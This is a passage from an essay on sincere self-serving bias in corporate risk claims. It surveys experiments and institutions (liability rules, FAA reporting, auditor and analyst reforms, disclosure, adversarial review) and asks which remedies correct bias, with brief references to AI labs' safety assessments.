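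The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

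These results suggest that the agents believed their own figures. They are weaker evidence of how well accuracy incentives work, because every agent got the same $3 offer and the gap might have been wider without it. Three dollars is also very little compared with what people can gain or lose in their careers.

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) varied the reward for accuracy by a factor of up to 200. In their first experiment, people saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One tilt carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock a few seconds later. The answer had no effect on the shock, so people did best by answering as accurately as they could. But they identified the harmless pattern correctly 72.3% of the time and the threatening one only 68.6% of the time, a difference the researchers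 call wishful thinking. In three more experiments, they replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | People | Task and threat | Reward for accuracy | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern; electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern; loss of money | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns; loss of money | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
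| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue; loss of money | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

The larger reward did not clearly reduce wishful thinking across the whole group in any of the four experiments. People cared about the money, since they took longer to answer when more was on offer and reported concentrating harder. In the second experiment, when the larger reward was available, their bias cost them about £0.87 each in expected earnings, roughly ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them.

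The result contradicts the model that Engelmann and colleagues started with, in which people trade the comfort of a pleasant belief against the cost of being wrong. In simplified form, the model is

wishful thinking = D ÷ (M + C)

Here D is the strength of the dread, M is the reward for accuracy, and C is the mental effort of distorting the evidence, which is greater when the evidence is clear. If C were worth £5, raising M from £0.05 to £10 should cut wishful thinking by about two thirds, but it stayed roughly the same. Making the possible loss fifty times larger had no clear effect either. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may take no effort up to a limit and be impossible beyond it, and that the limit depends on how ambiguous the evidence is.

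On this account, a reward can still work if it leads people to get better evidence. In the fourth experiment people could do that by counting the dots, for which they had up to 40 seconds. The larger reward did not reduce bias among the just over half who said they never counted, but it did among the 38% who sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear bias. People chose whether to count, so those who counted may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the experimenters controlled how hard the patterns were to read, and in all four experiments wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were harder.

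A reward for accuracy might lead a company to get clearer evidence about a risk, which it can often do by running more tests or studying how similar products turned out. If no test could settle the question in time, the company might work hard and conscientiously but still reach the same biased answer.

In Engelmann and colleagues' summary, earlier experiments had mixed but mostly discouraging results. Simmons and Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions about their team, but the fans were still too optimistic. Zimmermann, however, found that payments could reduce self-serving bias in what people remembered.

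Dread also affects beliefs differently from the hope of profit. In a fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues presented the same payoffs to 600 people, as losses to some and as gains to others. Wishful thinking was about 14 points among those facing losses, while those facing gains were slightly pessimistic. An executive who fears losing a job may therefore be more prone to this kind of bias than one who hopes for a bonus, although the agents in the 2010 valuation experiments had nothing to dread and were still biased.

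### Answers that people don't believe

Payments for accuracy can also change what people report without changing what they believe. In *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on inflation before the 2024 presidential election and a similar number after the new president took office. Among people paid a flat fee, Democrats' forecasts of inflation over the next year rose from 1.7% to 11.6% as a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House, while Republicans' forecasts fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Other people, chosen at random, could earn up to $10 if their forecast proved accurate a year later, and the gap between the parties was about 70% smaller among them.

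Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement came from people expressing party loyalty by giving answers they didn't believe. The rest looked like sincere belief distorted by political feeling. That fits the argument for matching remedies to causes. In the running example, a payment like this would raise the published 1% to the insider's sincere 4%, but no higher.

The money may also have made people think harder or look things up, in which case part of the 70% was sincere belief responding to an incentive. Rholes and Wabitsch describe politically motivated reasoning as at least partly sensitive to incentives. They also cite work by Peterson and Iyengar, in which paying people for correct answers on topics such as climate change and firearm sales closed only a third of the partisan gap. How much bias an incentive can remove seems to vary a lot with the subject.

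### Liability that ignores what the company believed

An incentive may change what a company does even if it doesn't change what the company believes. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Neither requires proof that anyone knew of the danger.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $4 million safeguard would cut that chance to 2%. The safeguard prevents $8 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But suppose the company sincerely believes the risk is only 45% of its true level. It then thinks the chance of harm is 4.5% without the safeguard and 0.9% with it.

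Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $4.5 million in damages if it skips the safeguard. If it buys the safeguard, it expects to pay $4.9 million, which is $4 million for the safeguard plus $0.9 million in damages from the remaining risk, so it doesn't buy. Under a negligence rule that requires the safeguard, buying it ends the company's liability. The company then buys the safeguard because $4 million is less than the $4.5 million it expects to pay in damages otherwise.

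| Share of the true risk the company perceives | Expected cost of skipping the safeguard, under either rule | Expected cost of buying it under strict liability | Expected cost of buying it under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10m | $6m | $4m |
| 45% | $4.5m | $4.9m | $4m |
| 25% | $2.5m | $4.5m | $4m |

A company that perceives only 25% of the risk skips the safeguard under both rules. In general, if b is the share of the risk that the company perceives, it buys the safeguard when

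strict liability: b × 8% × $100m > $4m, so b must be above 50%

negligence: b × 10% × $100m > $4m, so b must be above 40%

A company can be more biased and still take care under a negligence rule, because taking care frees it from liability for the whole 10% risk, including the 2% that remains. The insider who believes the risk is 4% when the evidence warrants 10% perceives only 40% of it, and so would be indifferent about taking care even under this rule.

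This advantage also depends on courts that work well. If victims won only half the cases they should, the company would need to perceive more than 80% of the risk for the negligence rule to work. To establish that a reasonable company would have bought the safeguard, a court also needs an estimate of the risk from somebody other than the company. And the rule doesn't correct the company's claims. The company that perceives 45% of the risk would buy the safeguard but still sincerely publish a figure of 0.9% when the true figure was 2%.

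Larger damages can also offset the bias. A company that perceives 25% of the risk would buy the safeguard under strict liability if damages rose above $200 million, provided it had the money to pay them. But a company that saw the risk accurately would then spend up to $16 million on a safeguard that prevents $8 million of harm.

Franzoni, in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, ranks the two rules differently. In that analysis, precautions depend on the potential injurer's beliefs under strict liability and on the potential victim's beliefs under negligence. Strict liability with damages larger than the harm is best when the injurer sees less risk than the victim does, and negligence is best when the injurer sees more. Part of the difference is that the worked example assumes the company is wrong, whereas Franzoni judges the rules by how well they serve both parties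 given what each believes. That makes sense for an honest disagreement between equals, but less so when one side's estimate has drifted towards its own interests.

Other legal economists are more doubtful that liability works on optimists. Parisi and Luppi (2009), in *Beyond Liability*, argue that people who think accidents are less likely to happen to them than to others will take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they have accurate statistics. Luppi and Parisi (2016) conclude that the most effective way to correct optimism may often be to "forgive" it, by shielding optimists from liability for the harm they cause. One possible reason is that potential victims take more care when they can't count on compensation. The public can rarely do that with a risky product, because the company's own claim may be all they know about the danger.

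### When it is safer not to know

Knowledge-based liability can make it expensive for a company to learn about a danger. If a company owes damages only when it knew of the danger, one that sincerely thinks its product is harmless won't buy the same safeguard and will owe nothing. If it commissions a study and learns of the danger, it has to spend $4 million on the safeguard or face $10 million in expected damages. The discovery therefore costs it $4 million, plus the price of the study. Under strict liability, the same study would save it $4 million by reducing its expected costs from $10 million to $6 million.

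The law usually treats recklessness like knowledge, so a company that openly refuses to test its product may still be liable. A company that runs plenty of tests, but mostly ones likely to go well, is much harder to catch. Some laws reduce this problem by protecting only beliefs that were both sincere and reasonable. The good-faith exception in California's frontier AI law is one example.

It is harder to tell whether people respond to penalties for lying by deceiving themselves. William von Hippel, a psychologist, and Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. Someone who believes a false claim isn't hiding anything, and so avoids the signs of nervousness that a liar may show.

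Economists tested this idea on 288 people who had just taken an intelligence test. Half of them learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before the meetings, all participants privately estimated their chance of having placed in the top two of their group of four, and they could earn money for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade others put the chance at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The difference is no longer statistically significant if one unusual answer is left out, but a repeat with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. When random variation in feedback made people more confident, the people they met rated them more highly.

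Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When people could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to turn up good news. A product team that expects to defend its product in public might similarly choose safety tests that the product is likely to pass.

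These experiments tested the effect of expecting to persuade someone, not of fearing a penalty for lying. The repeat experiment also found no sign that people deceive themselves to feel less guilty about lying. Engelmann and colleagues found that self-deception barely responds to a 200-fold increase in the reward for accuracy, so it may barely respond to a larger fine for lying either. People do have an incentive to believe convenient falsehoods, but the evidence that penalties make individuals believe them is indirect.

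A company can respond to a penalty for lying even if no individual does. Suppose ten managers' sincere estimates of a product's risk range from 1% to 10%. If the company asks the one who believes 1% to write the risk statement, it gets a low figure without anyone lying or changing their mind. A heavier penalty for lying makes that manager a more attractive choice, because any of the others would have to publish a less convenient figure or break the law.

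### What people stop writing down

Penalties that depend on what a company knew also give honest companies, as well as dishonest ones, a reason to keep fewer records, because an opponent can use records to prove knowledge. Suppose five engineers estimate a risk at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 12%, and the company sincerely settles on 5%. If there is an accident, the victims' lawyers will show the court the fifth engineer's email estimating 12%. The company may still win, but its defense would have been easier if that engineer had raised the concern in conversation instead.

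Correcting sincere bias depends on the same records that can expose lies. An engineer whose estimates are always too low can learn from the pattern only if somebody kept the estimates, and a reviewer can't check reasoning that nobody wrote down. Stronger discovery could expose more lies, but it could also make sincere bias harder to correct if people respond by keeping fewer records.

The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because conversations that replace emails leave few records for researchers to count. Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts after shareholder suits became harder to win, which suggests the opposite effect, but their public statements are a poor guide to what they write in private.

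### How American aviation treats honest and deliberate violations

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary programme for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems. It encourages people to record their mistakes but does not excuse deliberate violations. The reports go to NASA because, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator decided it would get more information if a third party received the reports and kept the senders anonymous.

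NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the sender, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes other details that could reveal who was involved. The FAA promises not to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA asks people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes such as drug running, and passes any such reports to the authorities with the sender's identity attached.

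The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way. If it does, the sender can use the stamped strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA can then make a finding that the person broke the rules, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
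- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

A pilot who deliberately broke a rule can therefore still report it, and the FAA will not use the report against them unless the violation was a crime or led to an accident. But the pilot gets no protection if the FAA finds out from somebody else.

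The line between inadvertent and deliberate can be hard to draw. AOPA, a pilots' association, discusses this condition in an article for its members, *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*. A pilot who misreads an altimeter has clearly made an inadvertent mistake. But a pilot who is keen to get home might fly on towards bad weather, sincerely expecting to stay within the rules, and end up breaking them. The decision to fly on is deliberate, but the violation is an unintended result of a convenient belief.

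Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* says the system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, and Boldmethod, an aviation website, gives a total of more than 1.5 million. Many people, then, will report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a body that doesn't punish them. We can't tell from these totals how many would have reported without the waiver, or how many accidents the reports prevented.

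The waiver is better suited to honest error than to self-serving bias. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude will often notice afterwards, but people with a biased belief don't think they have made a mistake, so they see nothing to report. The ten-day limit partly addresses this, because the ten days can start when the person should have noticed the violation, even if they didn't.

A similar rule could apply to risk claims. Suppose a company sincerely publishes a risk of 4%, and its staff later realise that the evidence supports 10%. If the company faced no penalty when it corrected the figure within ten days, but could be penalised if it stayed silent, it would have less reason to avoid putting the new analysis in writing. The rule would have little effect on a company whose staff never reach the 10% estimate, unless an outsider could show that they should have.

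## Does separating judgment from financial stake reduce sincere bias?

Structural separation is meant to prevent a financial stake from shaping a risk estimate. A company or regulator can assign the estimate to someone with nothing to gain from the result, or keep the estimators from learning what they stand to gain until they have made their estimate.

Both approaches assume that bias enters early. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that bias usually enters while the auditor is still working out what the accounts mean. Many people instead imagine an auditor who first reaches a fair view and is then tempted to report something else.

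A biased judgment can seem reasonable to the person making it, as one experiment shows. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes how the psychologists Messick and Sentis told people that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work, and asked what another person should get for ten hours. The average answer was $35.24 among people told that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 among those told that somebody else had. Paying the same hourly rate would give $35.71, and paying both workers the same total would give $25. Both principles are defensible, so people only had to give a little more weight to the one that suited them.

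People can also choose comparisons that suit them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were comparable to their own. Each side tended to give answers that favoured its own position. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) cautions that some of the answers may have been strategic and that the study was not an experiment. Still, a product team that decides which earlier products resemble its own has the same kind of freedom.

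More information can make sincere bias worse. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate under the threat of a costly strike. They found that negotiators' views of a fair outcome were more self-serving when they had more background information about the dispute. A long safety file may similarly give a biased reader more evidence to choose from, unless the extra evidence is also clearer.

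Warnings about self-serving bias don't seem to help much. In one experiment, researchers described the bias to negotiators in detail and tested their understanding of it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the negotiators became convinced that their opponents would be highly biased but thought they would not be biased themselves. Babcock and colleagues report that the warning had no effect on the size of the bias or the chance of a settlement.

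### Learning the stake after making the judgment

The best-known test of hiding people's stake from them is Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues' *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of people read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each person privately predicted what a judge had awarded and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and delay cost both sides legal fees. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

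Half the pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the file. In this group, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. The other half learned their roles only after they had read the file and made their predictions, and 6% of those pairs failed to settle.

The second group made their predictions before learning their roles, so the predictions could not have favoured their own side. It is more informative that most pairs still settled after learning their roles, even though they had money at stake and half an hour to persuade themselves that their case was stronger than they had first thought. This fits the hypothesis Autor gives for the experiment, that it's easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it.

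The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful because they found that the effect of knowing one's role operated entirely through how people weighed the legal arguments, as the theory predicts.

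*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested the same idea on paid advice. Advisers were more likely to recommend the investment that carried a commission if they learned which one it was before evaluating the options rather than afterwards. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) followed this up with more than 9,000 advisers.

In their experiments, an adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be a good version worth $1.60 or a bad version worth $0.80. The adviser got one piece of evidence about B, a ball drawn at random from an urn and worth either $2 or nothing. The adviser also earned $0.15 for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

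Suppose the ball is worth nothing and the commission is on B. The chance that B is the good version falls from a half to a quarter, so B is now worth

(¼ × $1.60) + (¾ × $0.80) = $1.00

An adviser who recommends B anyway gains 15 cents and costs the client 20 cents on average. Every adviser saw both the ball and the commission before making a recommendation, and only the order varied. When the ball and the commission favored different products, advisers who saw the ball first were more likely to recommend the product that was better for the client.

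In the main experiment, advisers said whether they preferred to see the commission or the evidence first, and had a 75% chance of getting their choice. Among advisers who got their choice, those who saw the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them when there was a conflict. Some of this gap could reflect differences between the people who make each choice. But there was no gap between the two groups among advisers who did not get the order they asked for.

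If the second gap was exactly zero, the effects of order alone on the two types of adviser add up to the whole 19 or 20 points, so seeing the commission first made self-serving advice about ten points more common on average. Hiding the commission at first helped, but many advisers still followed it once they knew what it was.

The original stakes were tiny, so Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also ran versions with stakes ten and a hundred times as large. The effect of order did not change significantly, although these versions had only 275 and 110 advisers.

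### Who would agree to be kept in the dark?

Some advisers did not want protection from their own bias. When the choice was free, 55% of those who said they worked in finance or law chose to see the evidence before the commission, as did 45% of a general online sample. When seeing the evidence first cost five cents, a third of the commission, 30% paid for it. When seeing the commission first cost the same amount, 41% paid.

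Advisers who behaved more ethically in a separate task were more likely to choose to see the evidence first. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to attract the people who need it least. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let third parties set the order for advisers, the third parties were more likely to put the evidence first if their own pay depended on the client's outcome rather than the adviser's. This is a reason to let someone who answers to the public, rather than the company, decide what a risk assessor knows.

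The 41% are hard to classify as liars or sincere believers. They paid for the order that made self-serving advice easier, which looks deliberate. But their beliefs about the product were affected too. Advisers whose evidence conflicted with their commission ended up closer to their initial beliefs, as if they had hardly seen the ball. By the working test of whether speakers believe what they say, some of them were sincere, even though they had helped cause their own bias.

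A stake can be hidden only from someone who doesn't already know about it, so this safeguard is more practical for outsiders than for an engineer who owns shares in the company. Christopher Robertson, an American law professor, has proposed that lawyers find expert witnesses through an intermediary, so that the expert writes an opinion without knowing which side asked for it. A company could do something similar with part of its own work by mixing its products' test results with those of competitors' products and removing the names before its analysts grade them.

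### Experts who know which side hired them

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested professionals doing their usual work. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score the offenders on two standard risk assessment instruments. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

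Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations in some comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of defence experts looking at the same file. The gap was generally larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which left more to the expert's judgment, than on an instrument that relied mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

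The experts' fee did not depend on the score, though some may have hoped for more work. The experiment also assigned experts to sides at random, whereas lawyers in real cases can look for an expert who already leans their way. Letting one side choose the expert could therefore have a larger total effect than the experiment suggests.

Removing a financial stake may not remove sincere bias. In the motorcycle experiments discussed in MIT Sloan Management Review, identifying with a side was enough to bias people's predictions, even though they gained nothing from bias and could earn a little for accuracy. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, note that earlier research had found the same tendency in lawyers and law students representing a client.

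Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", because Engel and Glöckner found in 2013 that the bias persists after people have given up the role and any motive that came with it. If so, it may not be enough for a company's safety chief to sell their shares before signing a risk assessment, or for a regulator to hire someone who left the company last month. The person would have to give up the stake before studying the evidence. A risk assessor on a flat fee may also be biased if the company has introduced them to the team and told them they are there to help with the launch.

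### What happened to Wall Street's analysts

Stock analysts at investment banks used to have a strong incentive to rate shares favorably, because their banks earned large fees from the companies whose shares the analysts rated and could lose a client over a harsh rating. In 2000 the Nasdaq index fell 41%, yet Moore and colleagues report that 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations that year were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold".

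At least some analysts' favorable share recommendations were lies. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. The following year, ten large firms settled with federal and state regulators for about $1.4 billion. The settlement required them to separate research from investment banking, so that bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay and analysts could no longer help win banking business. The firms also had to pay for independent research for their customers for five years.

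*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Optimistic recommendations became less common. Before the change, analysts whose bank did business with a company were more likely than other analysts to rate it highly. Afterwards they were not, but they were still reluctant to give those companies a bad rating.

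So the separation seems to have removed part of the bias. It's hard to say how much of the change the settlement caused, because the dot-com bubble had burst, regulators had brought in other rules in 2002, and many firms had switched from five rating categories to three. We also can't tell from the figures whether analysts were lying less or forming fairer opinions. A banker who no longer controls an analyst's pay can't pressure the analyst to lie, and the analyst also has less reason to want the company to look good.

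However, Kadan and colleagues also found that share prices reacted less to the recommendations overall, which suggests that they had become less informative. Positive ratings became more informative, but neutral and negative ratings became so common that they were less informative than before.

A federal judge relaxed some of the settlement's terms in 2010. The settlement also matters less now because FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has required similar separation across the industry since 2015 under its Rule 2241.

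### Five changes to how companies hire auditors

Auditors have a more basic conflict of interest than analysts because the companies they judge pay them. Moore and colleagues proposed five reforms. Congress had already adopted parts of them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed.

| Reform | The pressure it removes | American law since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors sell no other services to the companies they audit | Fear of losing consulting fees | Bans many services, but not tax advice |
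| Auditors serve fixed terms and the client can't dismiss them | Fear of losing the audit | The lead partner has to change every five years, but the firm can stay |
| Auditors don't take jobs with clients | Hope of a future job | A one-year wait in some cases involving senior finance posts |
| Auditors make their own assessment of the accounts | The ease of approving somebody else's figures | Auditors still mostly judge accounts that the client has prepared |
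| The audit committee selects the auditor | Dependence on the managers whose accounts are under review | Requires a committee of outside directors to appoint the auditor |

Consulting was the most contested of these. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profit. An auditor who refused to approve a client's accounts therefore risked losing much more than the audit fee. But the research that Moore and colleagues cite is divided on whether high consulting fees made audits worse.

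The proposal that auditors make their own assessments comes from evidence that people are more cautious about making a biased proposal than about approving someone else's. The experiment with 139 auditors allowed a test of this. Half first decided whether the client's accounts met the rules and then gave the figures they thought were right, while the other half answered in the opposite order. Moore and colleagues found that the order made no clear difference. But swapping two questions is a mild version of the reform, since a real auditor could produce a valuation before seeing the client's.

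The audit committee gives auditors less independence than it seems to, because its members are directors of the company and answer to shareholders, who may also prefer good news. MIT Sloan Management Review lists stronger options, including having a government body appoint auditors or set their fees, an idea that researchers later tried with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most extreme option on the list is for government agencies to do the audits themselves.

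The evidence on rotation, or changing audit firms at regular intervals, is mixed. A new firm has no past decisions to defend, and Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which audit quality declined the longer a firm kept a client. But Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client. New auditors know less about the business, so they may be easier to fool.

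Italy's rules made it possible to separate the effect of an auditor's financial stake in reappointment from the effect of being new to a client. Auditors served three-year terms and could be reappointed twice, so in their third term they knew the client's business but could not win another term. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that the accounts auditors approved were more conservative in the third term than in the first two. They inferred audit quality from unusual accounting adjustments, an indirect measure.

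If this result is right, a single long appointment with no renewal would be better than frequent rotation. The auditor would have time to learn the business and would gain little by pleasing the client, at least if the client couldn't offer consulting work or a job afterwards.

### Why disclosing a conflict is a weak substitute

Disclosure tells the reader about a financial stake but leaves it in place. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* points out that disclosure is so popular partly because it is cheap and barely changes how people earn a living.

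American regulators have twice required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for other services. The first rule, from 1978, applied when those payments came to at least 3% of the audit fee. The SEC dropped it in 1982, saying it was of too little use to investors. In 2000 the SEC proposed restricting consulting by auditors, but accounting firms lobbied hard against the proposal and members of Congress pressed for something weaker. The SEC compromised by requiring disclosure again. Moore and colleagues note that this did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

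Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were higher. They suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration.

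One explanation is that advisers felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. Another is that they expected the guessers to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate. An adviser who does that knows the figure is too high, so disclosure may turn some sincere bias into deliberate exaggeration.

Ethical Systems describes later research by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people who learned of an adviser's interest felt pressure to satisfy it, much as a passer-by feels pressure to give money to someone begging. But other studies suggest that disclosure may work better when the people receiving advice are experienced or can punish an adviser who misleads them. Sah and Loewenstein also found that expecting to disclose a conflict can lead advisers to avoid having one, in which case disclosure works by removing the stake.

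Even a careful reader doesn't know how far to correct a biased claim. Suppose a company publishes a risk of 4% and discloses that the person who estimated it owns $1 million of its shares. The reader has reason to think the figure is too low, but can't tell whether the right one is 5% or 20%. In one study that Ethical Systems cites, doctors were less willing to believe industry-funded drug trials, regardless of the trials' quality. Readers who correct this way will discount sound work as well as bad.

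Some evidence from medicine suggests that removing the influence does more than asking people to estimate their own bias and correct for it. Doctors whose medical schools had restricted gifts from drug companies later prescribed less of two out of three newly introduced psychiatric drugs. This is only a correlation, and prescribing less of a new drug isn't always better for patients.

### What outsiders don't know

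Taking the judgment away from insiders can also mean losing what they know. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this objection. The accounting industry used it to defend consulting, arguing that a firm with deep consulting ties to a client was better equipped to audit that client's complicated accounts.

Whether an outsider does better depends on how much knowledge the separation costs. Statisticians often judge estimates by their average squared error, which has two parts:

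average squared error = bias² + random error²

Suppose the insider's estimate is six points too low on average, with a random error of one point. Its average squared error is 36 + 1 = 37. An unbiased outsider who knows less might have a random error of five points, for an average squared error of 25, which makes the outsider more accurate. If the outsider's random error is seven points, the average squared error is 49 and the insider is more accurate. The two are equally accurate when the outsider's random error is about six points.

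Averaging several people's estimates changes the comparison. With four independent outsiders, each with a random error of seven points, averaging halves the random error to 3.5 points and reduces the average squared error to about 12. Averaging the estimates of four insiders with the same stake barely helps because they are all biased in the same direction, so the average squared error stays at about 36. Outsiders lose this advantage if they all rely on the same misleading data from the company.

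That is a serious weakness if the company is willing to lie. Suppose a company runs 1,000 trials of a product and 100 fail. It hides 90 failures and gives an evaluator the other 910 trials, which include only ten failures. A competent evaluator with no stake will conclude that the failure rate is about 1.1%. This is further from the truth than the biased insider's 4%, and the public is more likely to believe it because the evaluator is independent. A reviewer of an AI lab who can examine only the tests the lab chooses to share could make the same mistake.

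The audit of the American drugstore chain Phar-Mor went wrong in this way. The company's managers inflated the value of the stock in its stores and overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. The auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, counted stock at only a few stores, and the managers knew in advance which ones. In 1996, a jury found the auditors liable to investors for fraud.

The investors also argued that the auditors had a financial stake. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the investors said that the partner in charge had missed out on extra profit-sharing for failing to sell enough of the firm's services, and had begun selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. If this was true, an auditor with no services to sell might have been more suspicious, but would still have had to visit stores unannounced to find the missing stock. Separation makes an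 evaluator more willing to see a problem, but the evaluator also needs powers of access like those that discovery gives to a court.

Outsiders have interests too. A regulator may face public anger for approving a product that injures people but hear little from those who would have benefited from one it blocked. A firm that sells safety tests does better if its customers think the risks are serious. If the evidence warrants an estimate of 10%, an outsider who sincerely believes 16% is as far off as the insider who believes 4%. People who mainly want to avoid accidents may prefer the outsider's error, but it can keep a useful product off the market.

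Some companies try to keep the inside knowledge by giving the judgment to a separate internal group. At Arthur Andersen, the Professional Standards Group was responsible for holding auditors to high standards. Its members had the expertise to question Enron's accounts and did not depend on Enron for their careers in the way the audit partners did. But the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron audit. Moore and colleagues therefore call for regulators and the law to protect such groups. That protection might bar managers from dismissing members or overruling them in secret, but the members would still be paid by the firm whose work they judged.

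## Does adversarial review correct sincere bias?

Adversarial review gives someone the job of finding what is wrong with a risk claim, but it does not remove any stake the reviewer has in that claim. The reviewer may work for the same company as the claim's author and own the same shares. An AI lab, for instance, might ask some of its own staff to attack its argument that a model is safe.

An insider who believes a risk is 4% may have all the evidence needed to conclude that it is 10%, but have read that evidence in a way that favors the lower figure. Structural separation gives the evidence to somebody who gains nothing from either figure. Adversarial review leaves the assessment with the insider but requires somebody else to point out the evidence that the risk is higher.

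### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

Babcock and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which people review their own position. They gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students, each with a plaintiff and a defendant who knew their roles before they read the file. In 23 pairs, both students then had to write down the weaknesses in their own case. Everyone predicted the judge's award and tried to negotiate a settlement.

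| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 | 1 |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Both sides had the same 27 pages, so the exercise added no facts, yet the gap between their predictions was nearly four fifths smaller. Pairs who wrote lists still disagreed about the award, but the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to predict the higher figure. The exercise seems to have removed the self-serving part of the disagreement and left ordinary error. But with only 23 pairs, the remaining gap could plausibly be anything from zero to about $17,000.

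The instructions may explain part of the effect. They told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants the opposite, so some students may have just moved their guesses in the direction of the hint. But warning people about the bias had changed nothing in the earlier experiment, so writing the list probably mattered more. Babcock and colleagues chose the technique because it had worked on other biases. In a 1980 study they cite, people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions.

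The students' opponents never saw the lists, so the students had no reason to hold back. A company that had to file its list with a regulator would have a reason, and might list trivial faults instead of serious ones. Even when the list is private, people may miss the most important weaknesses, which is a reason to have somebody else provide the criticism.
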